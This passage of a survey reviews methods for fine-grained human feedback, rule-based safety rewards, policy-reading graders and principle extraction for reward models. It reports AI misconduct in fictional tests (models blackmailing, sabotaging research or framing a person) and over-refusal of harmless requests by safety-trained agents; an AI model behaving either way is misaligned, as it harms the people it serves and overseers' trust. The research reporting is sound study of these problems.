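The supplied passages made the raters' work much easier, because a fact counted as correct only if a passage supported it. In open-ended research, raters have no such short list of evidence. For *DeepFact* (2026), specialists with doctoral-level knowledge checked claims in AI-written reports on their own subjects, and their verdicts were right only 60.8% of the time. The high agreement on facts in Wu's study is therefore a poor guide to how well raters would mark errors when they have to find the evidence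 themselves.

Developers also need to design the error types for each task. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, drawn from a pilot study of answers based on a supplied document. The researchers expect that tutoring, therapy and programming would each need a different list.

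### Marked spans as instructions for revision

CH-Wang and colleagues give the marks to the model that wrote the answer, Llama 3.1 8B, instead of training reward models on them. The model rewrites one disliked span at a time. Each version counts as better than the one before it, and the model is trained on these pairs. Raters highlighted 1,303 disliked spans in 277 answers, so one answer yielded several pairs.

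Raters took 455 seconds to mark two answers, explain the marks and choose the better answer, against 419 to make the choice alone. The difference was small because they had to read both answers carefully either way. Raters had negligible agreement on exact spans but moderate agreement on the better answer, with a kappa of 0.47. The researchers treat differences between raters' marks as additional information, since a rater who didn't mark a flaw might still agree with someone who did.

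Human judges preferred the resulting model to one trained on ordinary preference pairs. Its Elo rating was 1634 against 1465, which implies that it would win about 73% of comparisons. The study did not include a model that revised its answers without human marks, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the marks and how much from the rewriting. The study also tested only a model of 8 billion parameters.

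*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues at Apple, 2025) compared several kinds of feedback on screen designs. Each of 21 professional designers spent 10.5 minutes on each kind. Six researchers then looked at the resulting pairs of screens without knowing which one the designer's feedback favoured.

| Feedback | Screens judged | Researchers agreed with the designer |
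|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two screens | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Written comments | 152 | 57.3% |
| Comments attached to marked areas | 181 | 63.6% |
| Direct revisions | 64 | 76.1% |

Recognising that a revised screen is an improvement should be easier than choosing the better of two rival designs, so the agreement figures partly reflect how different the pairs were. The training results are more persuasive because designers spent equal time on each kind of feedback. Comments attached to marked areas produced the best model, even though designers judged almost six times as many screens by simply picking the better one.

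### Edits collected from ordinary work

An edit also shows where a fault is, and people who use AI for writing make edits anyway. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) took 1,282 model-written paragraphs that professional writers had improved, and trained reward models to score each edited version above the original. The best reward model chose the better text 74% of the time on a benchmark of writing quality, while leading language models did barely better than chance.

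Some edits correct mistakes that the model could not have avoided. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 medical encounters in which clinicians revised AI-drafted notes. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained something the model's input did not support, such as details from an unrecorded conversation with the patient. A model trained to reproduce these additions learns to invent information. On a public set of hospital summaries with simulated edits, training on the raw edits increased unsupported content. When the researchers removed the unsupported edits and those that reflected personal style, the model kept much of the improvement from training on edits and stayed largely faithful to its input. The raters in the 2023 study were less likely to cause this problem because they had to judge facts by the same passages the model had read.

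### Language models take over the marking

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) calls such detailed human labels an early proof of concept, too laborious for the amounts of data in modern training. Several recent methods have a language model find the faults instead. *BALTO* (2026) checks each claim against a reference document and penalises only the wrong part. If an answer misstates how far revenue fell, the penalty applies only to the figure. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides an ordinary preference score among the sentences and then the tokens, so no errors need to be marked.

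In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a much larger model, training one with 124 billion parameters to build web applications. People set the requirements with help from a language model, and a model then checks each application and finds the code that probably caused any failure. If the application scores below its group's average, that code gets three times the normal weight in training. If the application scores above average, the faulty code keeps its normal weight and the rest gets slightly more, because giving the faulty code extra weight would reinforce the fault.

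People may then check only a sample of the model's marks. In *Text2Grad* (2025), where a reward model writes a critique and highlights good and bad passages, human experts agreed with 94% of its annotations on code and 86% on a more subjective writing task. But approving a mark is easier than noticing an error that nobody has highlighted. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* reports that when people and models marked translation errors independently, people agreed with one another more than with the models on most types of error. The models had particular trouble with the rarer types.

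## OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards: a model answers the rule questions

Language models can replace people in judging rule violations as well as in marking errors. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe how OpenAI kept Sparrow's division of good behaviour into separate rules but had a grader model give most of the verdicts, whereas DeepMind had collected them from raters. People labelled only 518 replies, which the researchers used to check the grader and improve its instructions. OpenAI says in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has used the method since it launched GPT-4.

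### The trouble with instructing raters

Mu and colleagues wanted to control which requests the agent refused and how it refused them. Such a policy is hard to explain to raters, and where the instructions are vague, raters rely on their own habits. In one of OpenAI's experiments, raters ranked replies to requests about self-harm, and some favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions.

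Correcting such a mistake often means relabelling the data or collecting more, and so does changing the policy, because existing ratings reflect the old one. Mu and colleagues also objected to the broad principles in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, such as choosing the less harmful response, because these leave the model to decide what counts as harmful.

### From a policy to yes-or-no questions

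The researchers' example policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It assigns each kind of request one of three responses. A request for malware gets a hard refusal, which is a short apology and a statement that the agent can't help. A person who asks about methods of suicide gets a soft refusal, which declines but also acknowledges the person's distress and encourages them to seek help. The agent should comply with everything else, including requests that merely mention harmful material, such as a request to classify a hateful post.

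The grader answers questions about 21 propositions, such as that a reply contains an apology, criticises the user's request, or provides disallowed content. Ranking rules then sort each reply into one of five classes: ideal, acceptable but imperfect in style, unacceptable, illogical, or disallowed. The class depends on the request, so "I can't help with that" is part of an ideal reply to someone who wants malware but a failure when someone asks how to steal a base in baseball.

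Mu and colleagues split the policy into propositions because they had found that language models judge single, specific questions more accurately than they rate a reply against a long policy. For each proposition, the grader receives a description of the policy, a few worked examples and an instruction to answer only yes or no. The probabilities of those two words give the probability that the proposition is true, much as in Sparrow's rule reward model. But DeepMind had trained its model on raters' verdicts, and OpenAI only prompted its grader. The grader was a model trained purely to be helpful, which labelled disallowed content more precisely.

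### Checking the grader against 518 labelled replies

To get correct answers for testing the grader's prompts, the researchers had a model generate replies with various faults and labelled the propositions themselves. They labelled 268 replies to harmless requests, 132 to requests that called for a hard refusal and 118 to requests that called for a soft one. When the grader got a proposition wrong, they rewrote its prompt and ran it again. A better prompt improves every later verdict, unlike better instructions for raters, which leave the ratings already collected uncorrected.

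| Grader | Training compute, relative to the largest | Mean accuracy | "Contains disallowed content" | "Fully complies" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 7.4% | 37.0% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 92.5% | 61.8% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 92.9% | 64.6% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 96.9% | 82.9% |

*Agreement with the researchers' labels. The mean covers all 21 propositions.*

The smallest grader did worse than chance, and only the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4, was reliable. Its 93.6% accuracy may be slightly overstated, because the researchers measured it on the replies they had used to tune the prompts.

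The figures for disallowed content also overstate how well the graders did. They are what one would expect if the smallest grader answered yes to nearly everything, the next two answered no to nearly everything, and about 7% of the replies contained disallowed content. In that case, always answering no would be right 93% of the time, and the large grader would have avoided only a little more than half of the errors made that way. The large grader did worst on whether a reply fully complied, which requires judging whether an answer is complete and accurate.

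A bad grader tends to make an agent overcautious rather than dangerous. With the smallest grader, the combined reward scored a flawed reply above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons for harmless requests, but in 5% for requests that called for a hard refusal. With the largest, the rates were 1.5% and 0.3%. When the researchers trained agents with larger graders, over-refusal fell and safety stayed about the same.

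### One refusal through the formula

The reward for a reply $c$ to a prompt $p$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c)=R_{\text{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(p,c).$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human ratings of helpfulness. Each feature $\phi_i$ is a probability from the grader for one proposition or one of the five classes, and $w_i$ is its weight. To get the class probabilities, the researchers multiply the probabilities of the relevant propositions and rescale the results to add up to 1. A hard refusal has 20 features, 15 for propositions and five for classes.

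Suppose a user asks for malicious code disguised as a website. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses only the classes, with weights that Mu and colleagues tried setting by hand: 1 for ideal, 1/3 for acceptable, −1/3 for unacceptable or illogical, and −1 for disallowed. The other numbers are invented. If the grader gives a brief refusal probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 and 0 for the five classes, its rule score is

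$$0.90+\tfrac{0.06}{3}-\tfrac{0.03}{3}-\tfrac{0.01}{3}-0=0.91.$$

A refusal that lectures the user is probably unacceptable and scores −0.21. A reply containing the code scores −0.97.

| Reply | Helpfulness score | Rule score | Total | Total with weights four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 4.13 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.8 | −0.21 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
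| Malicious code | 2.6 | −0.97 | 1.63 | −1.27 |

With the original weights, the malicious code ranks first because the helpfulness model gives it such a high score. Making the weights four times as large puts all three replies in the right order.

The researchers therefore fitted the weights instead of guessing them. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four replies, typically one ideal, two flawed and one with disallowed content. For every pair in which the policy ranks reply $a$ above reply $b$, the loss is

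$$\max\left(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(b)-R_{\text{tot}}(a)\right).$$

The loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1. In the example, the original weights give a loss of 1.22 for the brief refusal against the code, and the larger weights give no loss for any pair. Raising the weights further would not lower the loss, so fitting reduces the helpfulness score's influence only as much as is needed to reach that lead. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category would have been enough.

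Fitting the weights addresses the weakness in Sparrow's reward, where a clear violation could have almost no effect because the reward averaged over 23 rules. OpenAI fits the weights to the total reward, including helpfulness, so a rule gets a larger weight if users' wishes often override it. However, the guarantee covers only replies like the synthetic ones, and an agent in training can find others. In tests on medium-sized agents, the fitted weights produced ideally worded hard refusals 77% of the time. The hand-set weights produced them 3% of the time, or 67.5% when multiplied by ten, and both hand-set versions led to more over-refusal.

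### Safety and over-refusal in the trained agents

Mu and colleagues compared three agents. One learned from helpfulness ratings alone, one from helpfulness ratings and human safety ratings, and one from helpfulness ratings and the rule-based reward. Members of the research team judged the agents' replies without knowing which agent had written each one.

| Agent | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
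|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so a low value in either pulls it down. The agent trained on human ratings was perfectly safe in this test but refused 15% of harmless requests, including the baseball question, while the agent trained with rules refused 3%.

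The rule-based agent's lead of 1.3 points over the helpfulness-only agent is less certain, because it is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 1.1 and could easily be due to chance. It is also a poor measure of how the agents handle dangerous requests, since only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a hard refusal and the safety column appears to count replies to all 353. If every unsafe reply was to one of those 70 prompts, the helpfulness-only agent gave unsafe replies to roughly 30% of them and the rule-based agent to about 14%.

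The agents differed more clearly on a harder test of 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. The grader classified 69% of the helpfulness-only agent's replies as free of disallowed content, compared with 96% for the rule-based agent and 99.8% for the agent trained on human ratings. Llama Guard 2, a Meta safety classifier not used in the training, ranked the agents in the same order, at 86%, 95% and 99%. The three agents performed about equally well on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

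### Whether the comparison is fair to the human raters

OpenAI's raters knew the policies and had been labelling similar prompts for several months. For each prompt in the same safety set, they sampled four replies, scored each from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines, and supplied an ideal reply. A perfect hard refusal scored 7, a wordy one scored less, and disallowed content scored 1.

The first agent trained on these scores refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The researchers had asked for varied replies but had not specified how often a harmless request should come with a badly scored refusal. Only a third of harmless requests did, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The safety ratings made up 1% of the reward model's data, but that was enough to make it score refusals nearly as high as helpful replies. For every harmless request, the researchers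 then replaced one of the weaker replies with a refusal from a list of about 50, and trained again. The 91.7 figure is for this retrained agent.

OpenAI therefore gave the human baseline more help than it might have had, and the result is good evidence about the two procedures as the company ran them. But it is weak evidence that a model judges rules better than people do, because the raters condensed the whole policy into one number while the model grader answered separate questions. The over-refusal also came largely from which replies raters were given to score, as it had in Anthropic's early assistant. For a closer comparison, OpenAI could have had raters answer the same yes-or-no questions and trained a rule reward model on their answers, as DeepMind did.

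Another experiment supports this reading. When the researchers added the rule-based reward to the reward model trained on human ratings, the share of harmless requests that a medium-sized agent answered rose from 75% to 92%, while its safety score fell from 99% to 96%. In a similar test with a reward model trained on outdated safety data, adding the rules improved safety and reduced over-refusals by about 10 percentage points. No one had to relabel the old data, and avoiding that work was one of the method's main aims.

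The test also takes OpenAI's policy as its standard. The judges were researchers who knew that policy well, so their verdicts can't show whether users would have judged the same way. OpenAI warns that handing safety checks to a model can reduce human oversight and amplify the model's biases, and recommends combining the method with human feedback. Mu and colleagues add that the method suits behaviour that can be broken into explicit, easily judged statements, and would be harder to apply to the quality of an essay.

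### Models that read the whole policy

An agent trained with rule-based rewards is not given the rules and has to infer them from its scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the agent the text of the policy, which OpenAI used for its o-series of reasoning models. The researchers put the relevant part of the policy in the prompt and had a model reason about it and answer. They then removed the policy from the prompt and trained the agent on the remaining prompt, reasoning and answer, so that it learned to recall the policy and apply it before replying. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a reward model that was given the policy scored the answers. Nobody labelled example answers by hand. OpenAI reports that the resulting model, o1, resisted more malicious requests and refused fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o.

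With GPT-5, OpenAI also changed what it rewarded. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that sorting requests into ones to refuse and ones to answer works badly when the user's purpose is unclear. Someone who asks what current will ignite a firework may be preparing a display or a bomb. Training now penalises unsafe replies according to their severity and rewards safe replies for being helpful. GPT-5 declines to give the electrical details but points the user to safety standards and offers to draft a checklist for suppliers. Under the 2024 rules, a hard refusal could contain only an apology and the refusal, so even a grader that applied the rules accurately would have rated this reply below ideal for its extra help.

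OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open graders of this newer kind. Each model takes a written policy and a text, then gives a verdict with its reasoning. A developer can change the policy without retraining the model. Human judgement still played a part at an earlier stage, because the models are based on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' verdicts.

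The accompanying report, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), tests them on several policies at once and counts a text as correct only if every verdict matches the reference labels. The larger open model succeeded on 46.3% of texts, GPT-5 on 43.2% and Safety Reasoner on 52.2%. Even a low error rate on each policy can produce scores like these. With ten policies and independent mistakes, a grader that was right 93% of the time on each would get all ten right on only 48% of texts. Still, a developer who needs to know exactly which rules a reply broke can't rely on these models alone. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better than a model reasoning from the policy, so human labels are still valuable for the most difficult risks.

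A model can also write the policy. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a one-sentence definition of a type of content and had it search the web for rules. When Llama 3.1 8B classified texts using the resulting policies, its average F1 was 0.792, compared with 0.752 using the definition alone. On a company's advertisements, the experts' policy was still the best overall. For financial claims, it scored 0.877 and the model's policy scored 0.597, because the company's standards depended on particular disclaimers that couldn't be found on public web pages.

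### Anthropic's preference for explained reasons

All these methods treat a written rule as the standard, whether a person or a model applies it. Anthropic has moved away from this for most of its model's behaviour. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values they want the model to have and explain their reasons, so that it could work out suitable rules itself. They keep a few absolute prohibitions, but expect good judgement to handle unforeseen situations better than rules would.

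They also worry about what a model learns from obeying a rule that doesn't serve its purpose. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this isn't in the user's interest, might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and act that way in other situations. OpenAI's grader had applied a related rule that soft refusals must encourage professional help. Mu and colleagues marked down a reply that told a suicidal user to reach out to someone but didn't mention professionals. Their rule was narrower than Anthropic's example, since it covered only requests involving self-harm, where recommending help is usually right.

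*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for Anthropic's view. The researchers used fictional tests in which a model acting on its own could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22% of cases. They then trained it further on different sets of examples.

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct in the tests |
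|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with ethical reasoning in the replies | 30 million | about 3% |
| More cases with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good conduct helped little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasons for that conduct made them far more effective. In the last set of examples, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Although these cases were unlike the tests, they worked as well as 28 times as much text about test-like cases. They also produced the best overall result on a separate, broader audit of misbehaviour, where training on test-like cases had not helped. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. Misconduct was 19% when the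 researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution better.

In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In tests with a smaller model, the benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

These experiments compare examples with and without reasons. None of the agents learned from a grader applying separate rules, so the results don't show that OpenAI's method generalises badly. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their techniques can't replace good reinforcement learning, and that they don't expect the techniques to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating.

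Reinforcement learning can itself generalise widely. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of training on realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty and openness to correction. OpenAI's model had not first been trained on documents like Anthropic's, but it scored better than a model given the same amount of reinforcement learning on 44 of 53 other benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also reduced deception and cheating in other fields. Because the traits were broad, these results suggest that the breadth of what developers reward may matter as much as whether they explain it.

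### The case for firm rules

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules are more predictable than a model's judgement, make violations easier to identify, and make it harder to talk a model into behaving badly. Rules suit cases in which mistakes would have serious consequences or the model's judgement may not be robust.

Windows on Theory's *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), a personal essay by Boaz Barak of OpenAI's alignment team, contrasts Anthropic's constitution with OpenAI's Model Spec, a collection of principles and rules that each carry a specific authority. Barak admires the constitution but would rely more on rules. He writes that "just like humans have laws, I believe models need them too", and more so if they become smarter. He would tell models which values and rules to follow instead of asking them to make their own choices.

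Rules also make judgements easier to check. Two people can read a reply and see whether it contains an apology or instructions for making a weapon, and a developer can measure how often a grader agrees with them. Whether a reply shows good judgement is much less definite, so a grader's answer is harder to check against human labels. An agent may therefore learn better from reasons while its developers still need rules to test it. Kutasov and colleagues themselves consider it sensible to train directly against some narrow faults, such as susceptibility to a particular trick for bypassing a model's safeguards.

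## NVIDIA's binary feedback: rule judgements drawn from written comments

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, turn raters' written comments into yes-or-no judgements, with no further work from the raters. They call the method Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback. A language model lists the principles that each comment applies and records whether the reply satisfied them. They then train a reward model on the results. Raters choose the criteria as they write their comments, whereas DeepMind's rules, OpenAI's propositions and the error types in *Fine-Grained RLHF* were fixed before anyone judged a reply.

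### The raters and their comments

The comments come from an earlier NVIDIA dataset, described in *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited more than 7,000 raters in over 80 countries to comment on models' replies, mostly to prompts from real users. Raters of science and programming replies needed a relevant qualification, such as a degree or experience in software engineering. All raters were allowed to check facts online but not to use a language model.

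Each comment was 2 to 10 sentences long and opened with a set phrase rating the reply from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Raters largely chose what else to mention, although NVIDIA encouraged those judging code to say whether it was well annotated and followed good practice. Three to five people commented on each reply, and NVIDIA kept the three comments whose overall ratings agreed most. This left 40,821 prompts with two replies each and up to three comments per reply, for a maximum of about 245,000 comments.

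### One comment through the pipeline

In an invented example, a user asks how to descale a kettle with vinegar, and a rater comments on the reply: "The response is mostly helpful. It gives the right mix of vinegar and water, and the steps are easy to follow. It never says to rinse the kettle afterwards. The part about chemistry is a little long."

The extracting model, DeepSeek V3, receives only the comment. For each principle, it has to quote the supporting words and then answer yes, no or partially. It might return the following list.

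| Principle | Words quoted | Satisfied? | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | "mostly helpful" | Partially | Removed as an overall verdict |
| Accuracy of information | "the right mix of vinegar and water" | Yes | Kept |
| Clarity of steps | "the steps are easy to follow" | Yes | Kept |
| Completeness | "never says to rinse the kettle" | No | Removed because one of the other two raters did not mention it |
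| Conciseness | "a little long" | Partially | Removed as a partial verdict |
| Safety | "warns about hot steam" | Yes | Removed because the comment contains no such words |

The researchers asked the model for quotations because it often invented principles when it didn't have to quote the comment. A program compared each quotation with the comment, allowing for slight paraphrase, and removed 2.2% of principles. Helpfulness made up 4.5% of principles, mainly because every comment opened with it. Another 13.8% were partial verdicts, which the researchers dropped because "partially" could mean anything from 10% to 90%.

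The last filter keeps a principle only if both of the other raters raised a similar one about the same reply. Raters use different words for the same thing, such as "correctness" and "accuracy", so a second model converts each principle into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two principles match if the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, exceeds 0.8.

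This step removed by far the most principles. Of 1.2 million, about 100,000 remained, or 33,000 when matching principles from the three raters count once. The comments with any principles left had 1.27 on average, which implies that roughly two-thirds of all comments had none left. A looser threshold of 0.7 kept 95,000 examples and a stricter one of 0.9 kept 11,000, but both produced worse reward models. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the filter compares principles and not verdicts, so it can keep "accuracy" when all three raters discussed it but disagreed about whether the reply was accurate.

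Three volunteers then checked 126 of the extracted judgements against the comments. A majority accepted 88.9% of them, and the volunteers agreed with one another moderately (a kappa of 0.45). This check tests whether the model understood the comment, not whether the rater was right about the reply.

### From a principle to a reward

The reward model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, reads a conversation and one principle and answers whether the last reply satisfies it. If $p$ is the probability of "yes", the reward is

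$$\ln p-\ln(1-p).$$

A $p$ of 0.5 gives a reward of 0, 0.9 gives 2.2, and 0.99 gives 4.6. Sparrow's reward used the probability itself, so a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 on one rule added at most 0.09. The same rise adds 2.4 here, so confident verdicts have much more influence.

The training data contain 1,414 different principles, compared with Sparrow's 23 rules, and a developer can supply a new one without retraining. But more than half are single words, such as "clarity", and the reward model isn't given the parts of the comments that supported them. Even if "completeness" had been kept in the kettle example, the model would have learned only that the reply was incomplete, not that it omitted the rinsing.

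### Comparison with preferences between the same replies

NVIDIA had also collected preferences between the same pairs of replies, so the researchers could train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model for comparison. They tested both models on their own benchmark, PrincipleBench, and on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which mainly measure whether a reward model scores a correct reply above an incorrect one.

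| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on preferences | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Trained only on whether replies were helpful | 79.9 | 71.4 | – |
| Trained on principles, always tested with "accuracy of information" | 81.9 | 70.9 | – |
| Trained on principles, tested with one chosen for each category | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| The same, but reasoning before it answers | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

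*Percentage of pairs ranked correctly.*

The model trained on principles clearly beat the one trained on preferences, but part of its lead came from the researchers' choice of a principle for each category of question, such as "correctness of answer" for mathematics. The preference model received no such guidance. When the researchers used "accuracy of information" for every category, the lead on JudgeBench shrank from 7.4 points to 2.0. Being able to choose the principle is a real advantage, because a developer who knows what matters for a task can legitimately state it. However, the principle for JudgeBench's reasoning questions was "ethical compliance", which has no obvious connection with them, and it is hard to see how a developer would have picked it without looking at the scores.

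The most persuasive result comes from the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where the worse reply has the more polished style. The preference model's accuracy fell from 89.2% on easy pairs to 64.2% on hard ones, while the principle model's fell only from 85.5% to 80.5%. Naming the quality to judge seems to have made style influence the model much less.

PrincipleBench tests qualities besides correctness. While collecting preferences, NVIDIA had asked raters direct yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply repeated itself or left out key information, but had not published the answers. Wang and colleagues used the answers on which all three raters agreed to build 487 pairs in which one reply satisfies a principle and the other doesn't.

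The principle model leads here by about ten pairs, which could be chance. The preference model scored 89.5% without being given the principle, presumably because a reply that is clearer or more complete is usually better overall. PrincipleBench is therefore a weak test of whether a model applies the stated principle. A stronger test would use pairs in which one reply was clearer and the other more accurate, and ask about both qualities. A model that ignored the principle would pick the same reply both times and get one answer wrong. The reasoning version did worst on this benchmark, and Wang and colleagues suspect that its earlier training on mathematics and code had made it focus too much on correctness.

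### The effect on the trained agent

The researchers then used the reasoning reward model to train Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Qwen3-32B wrote four replies to each prompt without seeing any principle. The reward model scored them on a single principle drawn from raters' comments on other models' replies to that prompt.

| Agent | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.0 | 67.6 |
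| Trained with the preference reward model | 47.5 | 67.4 |
| Trained with the principle reward model | 55.6 | 70.3 |

*Scores from language models acting as judges.*

The gain on Arena Hard is large, but the two reward models differed in more than their data. The one trained on principles reasoned at length before each verdict and took more than a hundred times as long as the preference model, which produced a score at once. Wang and colleagues also used their faster principle model to train a different agent, which improved too, but they did not train that agent on preferences for comparison. It is therefore still unknown how much the principles help a trained agent, apart from the benefit of reasoning.

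### AutoRule: rules from choices alone

Comments are expensive to collect, and most preference datasets have none. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) used a language model to propose principles that would explain raters' choices. In *AutoRule*, Wang and Xiong (2025) turned such principles into a reward. They showed the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 two replies, told it which one had won, and asked why a user might have preferred it. The model then extracted general rules from its own reasoning and merged the duplicates.

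This produced 25 rules from 256 pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset where a language model had supplied the preferences. One rule was "Avoid assumptions when ambiguity exists; seek clarification for insufficient context." Wang and Xiong also extracted 20 rules from human preferences, and these agreed somewhat better with the choices in their own dataset.

During training, a smaller model checks whether a reply satisfies each rule. The share of satisfied rules is multiplied by 10, reduced by 7.5 and added to an ordinary preference score. Breaking one rule out of 25 therefore lowers the score by 0.4, about ten times the penalty for one clear violation in Sparrow. Every reply is checked against all 25 rules, and a rule that doesn't apply counts as satisfied. NVIDIA's method, by contrast, uses only principles that raters raised about replies to the same prompt.

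An 8-billion-parameter Llama agent trained this way beat GPT-4 Turbo in 21.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for length. The best agent trained without the rules won 16.8%. The extracted rules don't account for all of the improvement, because the researchers had also told the checking model to answer yes only if the reply was concise. Without this condition, the agent won at most 16.5%. An agent trained with a length penalty but no rules won 16.2%, so the improvement depended on combining the rules with a human-written instruction.

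### Reasons that nobody recorded

A model that is told which reply won can probably produce reasons for either result. In one of Wang and Xiong's examples, the losing reply about zoos opens with "Did you know". DeepSeek-R1 first describes this as possibly engaging, then as possibly less formal, and finally lists it as a fault. The opening may have played no part in the original choice, whether a person or a model made it.

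In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used NVIDIA's comments to measure how often this kind of mismatch occurs. They asked models to choose between two replies and explain the choice. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same reply as the raters, its main arguments did not match theirs 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model trained to judge replies. Unlike AutoRule's, these models were not given the winner in advance, and some of their unmatched arguments may have been sound points that the rater overlooked.

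In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) found that substantially different lists of recovered principles could reproduce raters' choices equally well, so predicting choices well doesn't single out one list. The lists were also far from complete explanations. A model applying them matched about 65% of unseen choices, compared with 50% for guessing, and different models sometimes interpreted the same principle differently.

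Automatically inferred reasons still overlap with those raters give. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) automatically identified the main differences between pairs of replies in the Community Alignment dataset, where some raters had explained their choices. At least one of the four differences identified for a pair matched the rater's explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four features chosen at random. Movva and colleagues add that people struggle to describe their own reasoning accurately, so written comments are imperfect records of their reasons too.

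The task also affects what raters write. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), raters who scored replies separately mostly explained why each one was good, while those who ranked two replies wrote more about the differences. NVIDIA's raters could look at both replies before finishing, but they commented on one at a time, so they may have passed over faults that a direct comparison would have exposed.

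Above all, a comment contains only what its author noticed. NVIDIA kept three comments per reply partly because different people spot different problems, but its later filter discards any principle that one of the three failed to raise. The filter therefore drops a factual error that only one careful rater found, just as it dropped the point about missing rinsing advice in the kettle example. The researchers accept losing correct judgements to get more reliable ones. The filter protects against a mistaken rater, but it favours qualities that everyone can see, such as clarity.

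NVIDIA excluded unsafe prompts and told raters to skip any that remained, so the comments contain little about how to handle dangerous requests. The principle model still scored 96.9% on RM-Bench's safety questions when tested mostly with the principle "safety compliance", probably because Llama had already learned something about what the term means. Developers who need examples of a particular violation would still have to seek them out, as Sparrow's raters did.

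### Keeping more of the comment

Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba use raters' comments to train a reward model that explains its choices. The model gets extra reward when it picks the right reply and its main arguments match the rater's. A second model learns to predict this extra reward for pairs of replies without comments.

In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) preserve more detail by turning each comment into a checklist of points that a good evaluation of those two replies should cover. They had comments for 12,000 pairs of replies and trained a model to write checklists for another 48,000 pairs that had only preferences. With Gemma 3 12B as the reward model, their method averaged 70.3% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4% when the reward depended only on choosing the right reply and 67.2% with Alibaba's method. Agents trained with the new reward model also did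 better than those trained with either alternative.

When the researchers varied the number of human comments from none to 12,000, more comments led to better results, so human comments were still useful alongside the model-written checklists. For the 48,000 pairs without comments, each checklist is a model's guess at what a rater would have noticed. Li and colleagues check these guesses only by whether they favour evaluations that match the rater's choice, and an evaluation can match that choice for the wrong reasons.

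## DICES: 123 people judge the same conversations

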